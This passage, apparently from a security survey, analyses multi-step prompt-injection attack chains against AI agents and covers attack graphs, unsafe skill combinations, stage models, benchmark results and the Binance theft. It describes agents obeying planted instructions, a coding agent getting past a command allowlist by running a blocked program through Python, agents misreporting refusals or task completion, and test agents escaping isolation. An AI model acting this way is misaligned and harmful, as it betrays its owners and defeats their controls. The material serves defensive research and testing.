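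Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes weren't inadequate or lazy, but that each one showed where to look next. Anthropic paid successive rounds of bounties for reports of flaws. Meged thinks it was right to pay them but worries that paying for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat related flaws as separate and settled. That seems a fair criticism of how vendors use the reports, though they might receive fewer reports without bounties. Google called its response an update to the trust model, which Meged considers a better description of the problem.

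### When one agent instructs another

Agents can also pass authority to each other. A flaw in OpenClaw caused it to store messages routed from another session as if the user had typed them. If an agent in the sending session had read a malicious web page, it could pass on the attacker's instructions, and the model in the receiving session would receive them as the user's.

OpenClaw's fix records whether each message came from another session or was typed by the user, so the harness no longer presents the two as identical. However, a model may still obey a message that it can see came from another agent. A stronger control would check this record outside the model, for example to refuse a change to the approval policy unless the owner had requested it.

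Suwansathit and colleagues argue that communication between agents could help an attacker at all six stages in their model, yet they assign only 1 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories to it. They attribute the low count to how new such communication is rather than to a lack of risk, but this is hard to judge from a single advisory.

One agent can influence another without sending it a message, by changing its settings. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, demonstrated this with coding agents in 2025. A harness may stop its agent from editing the harness's own approval policy but treat another product's policy as an ordinary file. An attacker who manipulates the first agent can then gain whatever the second agent's new settings allow. Developers who run several agents under one account need to protect every settings file from all of the agents.

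Hegelich and colleagues point out that a shared folder can also connect agents with different permissions. For example, one agent might be able to read private data but have no network access, while another can use the network but not read the data. If the first saves a summary in the shared folder and the second uploads it, they leak the data together even though each stays within its own permissions.

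### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, and North Korea rejected the accusation. In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance said it suspected that an engineer's compromised laptop had given the attacker access to a service container.

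Binance gave a fuller account on November 3. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. The steps below come from The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Main method |
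|---|---|---|
| June | A wallet engineer downloaded a tampered installer while trying to install an AI coding tool | Malicious software |
| September | Another engineer ran a coding assignment from a fake recruiter on a work computer | Deception and malicious software |
| October 20 | The attackers used that computer to take over the machines of two wallet engineers | Internal AI tool |
| October 20 | They found a token on one machine that allowed them to deploy containers | Stolen credentials |
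| October 29 | They deployed a container, ran a script and reached the service that authorizes wallet transactions | Stolen credentials |

Most of the attack was ordinary intrusion. Binance detected the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, chief executive of Cybore, believes the fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and excessive deployment permissions did not require a language model.

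The internal AI tool nevertheless helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to machines with access to the wallet systems. It is unclear how, because Binance's initial report does not identify the function they abused, as Mynavi News notes. They might have injected instructions into the tool or used the first engineer's access to give it commands.

Hegelich and colleagues cite the theft as confirmation that an internal AI tool that can run commands on staff machines is, in a phrase they quote, "a remote-administration system with a chat window". The warning is useful, but Binance has not published enough to confirm that its tool worked this way. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

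### A vendor's flaw or an operator's mistake?

The case for blaming vendors is strongest when an operator has taken a precaution and the product ignores it. Someone who gave Gemini CLI a strict allowlist had no obvious reason to suspect that automatic approval made it ineffective. Claude Code's list of approved websites was part of the product, so a team could review its own workflow carefully and still miss the list.

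Vendors can reasonably reply that they do not know which secrets a workflow holds or who can see its output. In its documentation for Claude Code Action, Anthropic warns about prompt injection and acknowledges that attackers can bypass the tool's filtering of hidden text. An operator who reads this and still gives the agent a powerful token has accepted some of the risk.

Vendors have also rejected some reports because the software worked as they intended. Anthropic rejected the TrustFall report for this reason. Antunovic writes in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed, without shipping a fix, a February 2026 report about trust in a project folder persisting across sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI classed it as informational, and Google marked it as won't-fix. Antunovic agrees that the behaviour is by design but still calls it a vulnerability.

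As the vendor, Google repaired the allowlist, but its advisory leaves operators to decide whether their workflow handles trusted input and to harden it if it doesn't. The advisory also warns that some workflows may fail silently until operators adjust their allowlists. OpenAI was both vendor and operator. As an operator it separated the two jobs, and as a vendor it protected AGENTS.md, which could help customers who put two stages in the same folder.

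Some mistakes are mainly the operator's fault. Hegelich and colleagues cite a defence contractor who gave a personal coding agent administrative credentials and connected it to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Better product defaults might have limited the damage.

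## How can chains be found by analysing a system's design?

Researchers found most of the chains described so far by attacking one product at a time. A team can also look for chains in a system's design by listing what each part accepts and what it can then do, and checking which of these steps connect. This can reveal combinations that nobody has tried, but not those that depend on something the team left off the list.

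### From networks to agents

In an attack graph, each node is a condition or privilege, such as holding a valid token, and each edge is an action that takes an attacker from one node to another. *Thinking in Graphs* credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing the idea. Sheyner and colleagues later used model checking to generate these graphs automatically. Model-checking software explores the states a system can reach and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. If the rule is that no outsider may run a command on the host, any sequence that breaks it is an attack.

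Graphs of whole-system states soon become unmanageable, because a system with just 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a million possible states. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains that a graph can avoid this growth by giving each condition its own node, here 20 in total. MulVAL, a research tool from 2005, does this with logic. The analyst enters facts, such as which programs run on a server and which flaws they have, and rules for what follows from those facts. The software then works out everything the attacker can reach, much as in the invented two-route example.

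Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to applications with several agents. One of their rules counts an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input from the user, runs on a model with a known weakness to a particular attack, and has no input filter. Another rule extends the vulnerability to any connected agent that uses the internet and runs on a suitably weak model. They applied the rules to a trip planner in which one agent reads the request, another researches the destination and a third writes the itinerary. MulVAL derived an attack path that began with an injected instruction to trust a certain blog and ended with an itinerary that sent the traveller somewhere dangerous. Because the researchers had written the rules with this attack in mind, the example shows that a graph can represent the attack, but not that the analysis would have discovered it.

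If a rule is missing, the graph omits the route without warning. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found 38 publications that had added rules to MulVAL, but together these rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. One response is to have a language model write the rules from plain-language descriptions, which *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) explores for web security. This could reduce the work of writing rules, but someone still has to check that they are correct.

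### When a step depends on the model

In a conventional attack graph, an edge usually represents a flaw that an attacker can exploit whenever its conditions hold. An edge that represents a model following injected instructions works only some of the time, and the chance depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the context. A typical software flaw also gives an attacker only one new ability, while injected text can lead the agent to use any of its tools, so the graph needs an edge from the text to each tool.

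To handle the uncertainty, Gandhi and colleagues assign published attack success rates to these steps and multiply them along each path. When several routes lead to the same condition, they keep only the highest score. In the two-route example, this would give 0.365, the chance for Route A alone, instead of 0.493.

Multiplying success rates also assumes that the attacker tries only once. If an injection works one time in ten and an attacker can post 20 bug reports, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88% if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a model that detects one version may detect them all, but the attacker can change the wording between attempts.

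When looking for routes, it therefore seems safer to assume that the model will always obey, and to use success rates only to decide which routes to fix first. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) similarly separates an agent's tendency to follow a path from the harm that results if it does. A team can often estimate the harm even without a reliable figure for the tendency.

### Unsafe combinations of skills that pass inspection

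Skill registries such as ClawHub inspect each skill separately. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the weakness of this approach as a theorem: a combination is safe only if every skill in it is safe, but skills that are safe individually can still be unsafe together.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind CORA) presents KnotScryer, a tool that searches for such combinations. One pair it found combines a skill that reads GitLab issues with one that installs and runs software projects. A stranger who posts an issue can get the agent to read it with the first skill and then run the stranger's project with the second. The attacker in the study can only plant content that a skill will fetch, and cannot publish skills or change the user's request.

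KnotScryer first summarizes each skill by parsing its header, matching phrases in its instructions and scanning its scripts. The summary lists the skill's effects, such as sending data over the network, and its inputs and outputs, with the data type, sensitivity and origin of each. It also records the evidence for each entry.

KnotScryer then draws an edge from one skill's output to another's input if four conditions hold:

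- The input can accept that type of data.
- The agent can see the output.
- The agent can supply the input.
- The summaries contain evidence that the agent can do both.

KnotScryer reports a path only if it leads from a listed source to a forbidden end point, or sink, without passing through something that makes it safe. An edge alone is not a violation, since passing a document to a summarizing skill is normal.

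| Policy | Source | Forbidden sink | What makes the path safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | An unauthorized network transfer | Sanitization, declassification or explicit authorization |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or tasks | Sanitization or isolation |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A shell or an agent task | Explicit authorization |
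| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other saved state | Sanitization or authorization to write |

For each path, the tool replays the flow with a marker to confirm that it reaches the sink. A language model then judges whether one plausible task could connect all the steps. The model can reject or downgrade a path but not add one.

### How well did the predictions hold up?

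Li, Fu and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labeled clean by May 18, 2026, and it reported 612 chains. They attacked all 612 on an isolated network, using three agent frameworks with three models each. They tried each chain up to twice per combination of framework and model. In each attempt, they planted content where the first skill would fetch it and gave the agent a generic task that used that skill. They counted the attempt as a success if the agent then ran the last skill in the chain.

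| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average was 79.2%, which is high for predictions from static analysis. The table also shows that success rates vary with the combination of model and agent system, so a single published rate is a poor label for an edge. GPT-5.5 followed almost twice as many chains on OpenCode as on OpenClaw, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable on OpenClaw.

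Whether every skill in a chain passes inspection depends on which scanner is used. When Li, Fu and colleagues compared their results with those of a Cisco scanner, only 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%) consisted entirely of skills it rated safe. The scanner had flagged at least one skill in another 522 chains, though it could not identify the chains themselves. The remaining six had incomplete ratings.

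KnotScryer probably misses many usable chains. Among 1,062 popular skills, it proposed only 13, all of which worked with GLM-5.1 on at least one framework. A simpler method that matches risk labels proposed 829,462 connections among the same skills. The researchers tested a random 500 of these and succeeded in 16.5% of trials, which they present as evidence that KnotScryer removes noise. But even the 1.6% success rate on OpenCode implies about 13,000 usable connections. Some of these may overlap or do little harm, but KnotScryer's list of 13 is clearly selective. Without the condition that the agent must see the output, KnotScryer proposed 126 chains, of which about 50 worked per framework on average.

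Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how many chains the tool misses. The tool also does not follow data through shared folders, so it would probably not have found the instruction file that one stage of OpenAI's workflow left for the next.

The researchers reported the chains to the skill platform. There may be no flaw to patch in any single skill, but removing one skill can break a chain. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed", and a phishing e-mail made the agent send contract details to the attacker. When the researchers uninstalled the skill that had sent the details, the attack failed.

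### How common are unsafe pairs?

Li, Fu and colleagues do not report what share of combinations are unsafe, and dividing 612 by the number of possible pairs would not give that rate, because the search stopped at preset limits. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimate a rate more crudely, based on what skills can do but not on whether data can pass between them. They searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data, and defined ten dangerous combinations. The 651 skills that contained no dangerous combination on their own form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs the two skills together had a dangerous combination.

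Two language models and a human reviewer examined 200 of these matches, and the results imply that about 18% of all matches were real risks and the rest were false alarms. The researchers project that roughly 4% of pairs are risky, and at most about 7%. These figures cover only the ten combinations they defined.

A risky pair of skills may also make little difference to what the model does. Wang, Qian and colleagues directly asked six models to download and run a program. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills loaded, but in only 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that together provided the necessary capabilities.

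That request was explicit, so the test does not show whether content fetched by one skill can trigger another. In 27 separate trials with injected instructions, the models made no forbidden tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of those models, yet it often followed injected instructions in the KnotScryer tests. The difference is probably due to the attacks, since the 27 trials used abstract descriptions of capabilities while the KnotScryer tests used real skills.

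### Stage models as checklists

Attack graphs start from a system's components, while a stage model starts from past attacks and lists what attackers tend to do. A team can use that list to check for steps it has overlooked. Brodt and colleagues propose seven stages and apply them to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from their list.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Incidents |
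|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets text into the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its training or instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what the system contains | 1 |
| Persistence | Stores instructions that survive the session | 17 |
| Command and control | Makes the agent fetch new instructions repeatedly | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
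| Actions on objective | Steals data, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to five. None of the three incidents from 2023 had more than three stages, while seven of the 12 from 2024 (58%) had four or five, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 (71%). But the rise after 2024 could easily be chance in such small groups, and no later attack had more stages than the first five-stage one, an e-mail worm called Morris II from March 2024.

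The sample is also biased. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. Researchers have more reason to publish an elaborate new attack than a simple one that still works. Attacks that victims never noticed or disclosed are missing. A stage that appears rarely in the table may therefore not be rare in practice.

The number of stages also does not measure harm. An attack on Devin, a coding agent, had only three stages but installed malware. The model covers only attacks that begin with a prompt, so it excludes the browser attack on OpenClaw.

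### Where the published defences are missing

Chu provides a checklist of a different kind, a grid that compares seven layers of an agent system with how long an attack takes to do its harm. There are four time classes:

- T1 attacks take effect within one call to the model.
- T2 attacks take effect later in the same session.
- T3 attacks take effect in a later session, usually through stored memory.
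- T4 covers gradual drift in an agent's behaviour and backdoors that lie dormant in a model's weights until something triggers them.

Chu sorted 116 papers published up to April 2026 into the grid and found no defence in 7 of its 28 cells. Three of these cells concern the model itself (T2 to T4), and two concern outside components such as packages and tool servers (T3 and T4). The other two cover T4 attacks on tool use and on coordination between agents. Chu says three of the seven cells contain documented attacks, but this seems too low, because the survey's table also places six papers in the T4 cell for the model itself, including studies of backdoor attacks.

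A defence may exist even where a cell is empty, because Chu's search excluded most vendor advisories and conference talks, and one person did all the sorting. A filled cell is weak reassurance, because it records a defence's claimed coverage and not how well the defence works.

Chu also found that none of ten benchmarks for agent security tested T3 or T4 attacks. Papers since April have begun to test T3 attacks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) plants an instruction in one session, runs two harmless sessions and triggers the instruction in a fourth. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures separately whether an agent stores an attacker's text and whether the agent later retrieves it. *MemPoison* (2026) includes stored records that stay dormant until a condition is met, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) also tests poisoning through memory.

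*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 cases in which an agent encounters an attacker's instruction in one session and gets an ordinary task in the next, with the original text removed. When agents had stored an instruction from outside content, they followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. On average, they followed it, finished the task and showed no visible sign of trouble in 56% of cases. However, the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made the instruction easier to plant.

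Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an instruction and triggering it. *MemHarmBench* has one and *Injection-Execution Dissociation* has three, so both may miss attacks that take longer to develop.

These benchmarks leave the T4 gap open because they test poisoned memory but not drift or backdoors in a model's weights. Chu's survey includes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoored models, but does not count it among the ten, presumably because it tests models rather than agents.

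### Drawing a graph for one system

A team that runs one agent has an easier task than a registry with thousands of skills, because it knows which tools the agent has and who can reach them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcomes to prevent, such as a stranger running a command or reading a key.
2. List every place where an outsider can leave text or send a request, including issues, web pages, shared folders and local ports.
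3. For each tool, settings file, credential and store of saved data, write down what an attacker needs in order to use or change it and what they would gain. Note the code or setting that supports each entry.
4. Assume that the model obeys everything it reads, and connect outside text to every tool the model can call.
5. Work backwards from each outcome to the outsider's starting points. Discard a route only if a specific check blocks it, and record which one.
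6. Use the seven stages and published incidents to look for missing entries, especially ways for text to survive a session or reach another agent.
7. Find the cuts, and choose the most harmful routes to test on the running system.
8. Repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a tool or skill or changes a permission.

The third step, applied to Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers, would have put both halves of Cyata's attack on the list, although each half is normal behaviour by itself.

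## How can a whole chain be tested on a running agent?

A graph drawn from a system's design shows routes an attacker might take. To learn whether a route works, and how often, a team has to attack a running copy of the agent and record what happens at each step.

### What a whole-chain test needs

The agent needs a realistic task that makes it read the attacker's text. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, asked agents to post a comment on a GitLab issue saying that work on it was under way. The attack was in the issue's description, but an agent could post the comment without reading it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) fixes this by making the correct comment depend on the description.

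The tester also has to decide what the attacker can do at the start. Evtimov and colleagues criticize earlier tests that gave the attacker control of a whole web page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout page can steal card numbers without an agent. In their benchmark, the attacker can post issues and comments but cannot change the page's layout or other people's comments.

In a test, the attacker's goal should be a change in the system's state, such as an altered file or a key that arrives at the attacker's server. The agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent can refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call, or report a task as finished when it isn't.

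Recording each stage lets the tester see where an attack stopped. The test also needs a separate measure of useful work, since an agent that refused everything would pass any security test. To find out what a control contributes, the tester runs the same task and attack with and without it, keeping everything else fixed.

Some of the attacks will probably succeed, so the agent should run on an isolated machine with fake secrets. In OpenAI's July tests, the isolation failed and agents broke out into the company's research cluster.

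### An invented example with 100 trials

Suppose a team runs 100 trials in which a coding agent reads a bug report containing an instruction to run a harmful program. In 60 trials, the agent adopts the instruction, meaning it starts planning to follow it. In 30 of those, it attempts a call to run the program. The approval policy stops 6 calls, so 24 reach the execution interface, the part of the harness that starts programs. A final check there blocks 18, and the other 6 change the host.

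| Stage | Trials that reach it | Stage rate | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts the instruction | 60 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent attempts the call | 30 | 30/60 = 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Call reaches the execution interface | 24 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Call changes the host | 6 | 6/24 = 0.25 | 0.06 |

Each stage rate is the share of trials that pass a stage among those that passed the previous one. Multiplying the stage rates gives the end-to-end rate, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.06.

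Of the 94 attacks that failed, the model resisted 70, the approval policy stopped 6 and the final check stopped 18. A team that recorded only the last line might credit the model with all 94. If someone removes the final check, perhaps because it also blocks legitimate commands, all 24 calls that reach the interface take effect and the end-to-end rate rises to 0.24, assuming the agent otherwise behaves as before.

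The same table helps estimate the effect of changing the model. If a new model always adopted the instruction and always attempted the call, the end-to-end rate would rise to 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 with every control still in place.

Fewer trials reach the later stages, so their rates are less certain. With 6 successes in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the end-to-end rate runs from about 3% to 12%. For the final check, which faced 24 calls, the interval runs from about 12% to 45%. A tester can narrow that interval by sending harmful calls straight to the check. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on a sandbox for browser agents, describes a similar test that used a script to carry out the attacker's actions as a fully compromised agent would, because the attacks in WASP rarely reached their goals. Such a test measures the later controls well but doesn't measure how often a real agent would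 reach them.

### Diverting an agent and completing the attack

WASP provides early evidence that attacks can divert an agent far more often than they achieve the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues defined 21 attacker goals on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, including deleting a project, adding the attacker's key to a repository and changing the owner's e-mail address. Depending on the model and agent, 16% to 86% of attacks diverted the agent from its task, but only 0% to 17% achieved the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates, at 85.7% for diversion and 16.7% for completion.

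Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability, since they often got lost before finishing the attacker's task. This is poor protection because it disappears as agents improve. A more capable agent could be much more dangerous to its owner even if it is no easier to divert.

An agent may also ignore an instruction only because following it takes too much work. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) separates this from real resistance by varying how much effort the attacker's goal takes. The goal can be completed on the page the agent is already viewing, one click away, or several pages away. The easiest goal only requires clicking a highlighted link.

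Researchers who count different stages as success can report very different rates for the same agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion on WASP as a successful attack, even if the attacker's goal is not met. This standard makes sense for a defence meant to stop every diversion, but it would put o1's rate at 86% instead of 17%.

### Following a marked payload from stage to stage

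In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked attacks by putting a unique random token in each injected instruction. Software then searched every tool call for the token and logged four stages: exposed (the token appears in something a tool returns), persisted (an agent writes it to shared memory), relayed (a second agent reads it there) and executed (it appears in an outgoing message). The study covers 950 runs with five models, including runs without an attack.

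In one scenario, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and a second agent used the summary to write and send a report. The first agent always saw the token. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat copied it into memory in all eight of their runs, and the second agent always sent it out. With GPT-5-mini, this happened in 3 of 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote the token to memory in 40 runs.

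With the Claude models, the attack never reached the second agent in the pair, but an outcome-only test would give them a score of zero and suggest that both agents were safe. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, the token leaked in two of three runs. Wang acknowledges that three runs are far too few to establish a rate, but they show that the second agent could fail.

The abstract of a later version of *Kill-Chain Canaries* attributes resilience to architecture, such as which agent writes to memory, and not just to which model is used. The effects of architecture and model are hard to separate here, because placing an agent first helped only when its model filtered what it wrote.

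Results also depended on where the attack entered. DeepSeek Chat followed none of 24 instructions planted in stored memory and all eight planted in tool results. Testing only one of these channels would have made the model look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

One scenario tested privilege escalation directly, using an injected instruction to call a tool that raised the agent's privileges and then take a restricted action. The attack worked in only 2 of 132 runs. Wang thinks the low rate is due more to the bluntness of the instruction than to any real resistance.

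Checking for the token can misclassify runs. An agent that quoted the token in an outgoing message while refusing the instruction would count as compromised, though Wang inspected the 22 compromised runs used for one analysis and found no such case. The software would miss an agent that reworded the instruction without the token and passed it on. All the scenarios involve summarizing a document and sending a report, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

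A stage record is also useful for testing software that monitors agents for attacks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic records of agent runs. It labels each step as benign, the entry point of an injection that later takes effect, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted. A simple classifier using surface features found 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent acted for the attacker until the run ended, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent did so for one or two steps and then returned to its task. Testing a monitor only on complete takeovers would therefore greatly overstate its ability to detect attacks.

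### The same task with a control on and off

HarnessSecurity-Bench comes closest to testing the effect of each control separately. Zhu and colleagues built 23 coding tasks with working solutions. They then added malicious material, including project files, standing instructions, tool descriptions, stored records and outside services, without changing the user's request. They usually presented the harmful action as a normal part of the work, such as a validation step before a release.

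The researchers ran 2,500 trials, each in its own container, on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all with the model GLM-5.2. After the agent stopped, they ran two sets of automatic checks that the agent could not see. One set examined the agent's work, and the other looked for effects of the attack in files, databases and the records of receiving servers.

| Control | Attack success, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
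|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path limits | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| MCP permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% |
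| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The percentages are shares of checks, not of trials. One task has five attack checks, from emptying a job queue to deleting recovery snapshots, so a single trial can count five times. The two figures in a cell can be compared, but each control has its own tasks, so comparing cells in a column gives little evidence about which control is best.

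Unlike the others, automatic approval removes a safeguard when switched on. When it was off, a second model reviewed the agent's requests. A person might have approved more or fewer of the harmful ones, so 29.2% does not estimate how well human approval works. Results also varied greatly between harnesses. On Gemini CLI, automatic approval raised attack success from 3.3% to 100% while adding only 2.3 points of useful work.

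Network isolation almost eliminated the attacks in the tested tasks, but it reduced useful work by 24.5 points. Nearly all the lost work required the network. In one task, the agent had to install software packages from a registry, and the installation also ran a hidden program that sent data to the attacker. Claude Code's network policy blocked the registry, which prevented both the theft and the installation.

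Read-only mode caused an even larger drop, of 34.0 points, because most of these tasks required lasting changes to files. Any measured benefit would have been small, since only 8.3% of the attack checks had succeeded without it.

The denylist reduced attack success and also improved the agents' work. Without it, some agents copied a signing key into their reports, which made the reports invalid. With the denylist on, agents passed 29 more checks of useful work, 15 of them because the reports no longer contained the key.

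An average attack success rate may not describe any of the products tested. With path limits on, attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. The overall rate of 46.9% would mislead users of all three.

### Reaching a blocked program by another path

Half the attack checks still succeeded with the command allowlist in place, and one Qwen Code trial shows how. The agent was asked to fix how a program handled command-line arguments. Planted documents claimed that the fix needed approval from a checking program, which was malicious and not on the allowlist. When the agent tried to run the checker, the harness blocked it.

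The agent finished the legitimate checks with permitted tools. It then ran the malicious checker through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist because the task needed it. The trial passed all six checks of useful work and all three attack checks. In another trial with the same settings, the agent completed the task without running the checker, so the task did not require it.

The mistaken trust decision was to treat permission to start Python as permission for whatever Python might run. OpenClaw made a similar mistake with BusyBox. In the Python case, the agent found the bypass itself while trying to satisfy what looked like a requirement, so no attacker had to devise it.

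Zhu and colleagues recommend testing other ways of reaching any operation that a control protects. If the oracle only searches the log for the refused command, it will record that the control worked even when another program started the checker. An oracle that looks for the checker's effects on the machine will detect the attack whichever program was used.

This test changes one control at a time, so it cannot show how controls work together. Two controls that each halve the attack success rate may together stop almost every attack, or they may both leave the same interpreter unprotected.

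### Failures between components

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the points where one component passes work to another. It reports twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. For most of them, it gives one verdict per framework rather than a rate.

The experiment on tool chaining gave each agent a report to summarize and tools for reading files, encoding text and writing output. An injected instruction told the agent to read a secret file, encode the contents and put them in its report. All four agents read the secret, but they differed in how many of the remaining steps they completed. Every tool was available for a legitimate reason, and nothing checked whether this task justified using them together.

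In the experiment on stale file checks, the software checked and approved a symbolic link to a harmless report inside the permitted folder. The researchers then redirected the link to a private file elsewhere before the agent read it, and all four agents read the private file. Checking the location again when the file was read would have prevented this. By contrast, when a list of attachments included a path leading directly out of the folder, all four setups rejected that path and still processed the legitimate attachments. Three resolved the full path before opening the file, and OpenClaw relied on its sandbox.

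The experiment on delegated commands separated a planner, which could only read a maintenance request, from an executor that could use a shell. One request asked for an outgoing connection that would give a stranger an interactive shell. In all four frameworks, the planner turned this request into a command, and the executor accepted it without checking whether the planner was authorized to request it. A detector at the execution interface recognized the pattern and blocked the command.

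The stage record shows that the separation between planner and executor had failed, and that the outcome depended on a single pattern detector. A test that checked only the host would miss this and count four successes for the defence. The shell was also simulated, so the experiment does not show whether the detector would recognize the same request in another form.

Another experiment lacked such a final check. A component with no file access decoded a hidden instruction and automatically passed the text to a component that could create files. Three of the frameworks created the file the attacker wanted. LangChain also created a file, but a decoding error changed its name, and Lazer and colleagues count this as a partial success.

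The experiment on shell commands records the same four stages as the invented example with 100 trials. LangChain's agent adopted the malicious instructions, but an approval step interrupted it before any command ran. The other three agents resisted them. None of the hosts changed, but switching off approvals would be riskiest for LangChain's owner.

All twelve experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model well behind current ones. A newer model might have ignored the request to copy a secret, but it would probably still have opened the redirected link, because the user had asked for that file and the agent had no reason to be suspicious. The shared model may also explain why the frameworks so often behaved alike. Since Lazer and colleagues wrote some of the checks themselves, the results apply to the particular setups tested, not to the products' security in general.

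### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger range of models. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, such as leaking credentials, creating an administrator account and replacing a package source. The agents worked in containers and issued one shell command per turn. Attacks could appear in file names, file contents, settings files, terminal output or archives. The tests without added defences included 26,220 attacked runs across 19 models.

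Two oracles checked each run for a successful attack. The first was a set of fixed checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential. The second was GPT-4o-mini, which read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Averaged across models, the fixed checks found a successful attack in 15.4% of runs and GPT-4o-mini found one in 19.6%.

For GPT-5.4, the judge reported 12.6% and the fixed checks reported 19.6%, so the judge was not simply applying a looser standard. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with people on 219 items and found only moderate agreement, because the judge tended to overlook compromised runs. A panel of three models agreed with people much more closely. A single model judge is therefore a weak basis for a security claim, especially since this one, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the models under test.

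The share of attacked runs that the judge found compromised ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Sonnet's figure is misleadingly low because a spending limit cut many of its runs short, leaving it less time to do harm. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs but completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so an owner who checked only the finished work would usually have missed the compromise. Trajectory analysis suggested that GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a normal prerequisite and carried them out along with the user's task.

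The harness affected the results as well. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the drop could be chance, since each combination was chosen because it had worked once. The researchers did not replay failed attacks, so they would have missed any that worked only in Claude Code or Codex CLI.

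### Planting an instruction before the harm

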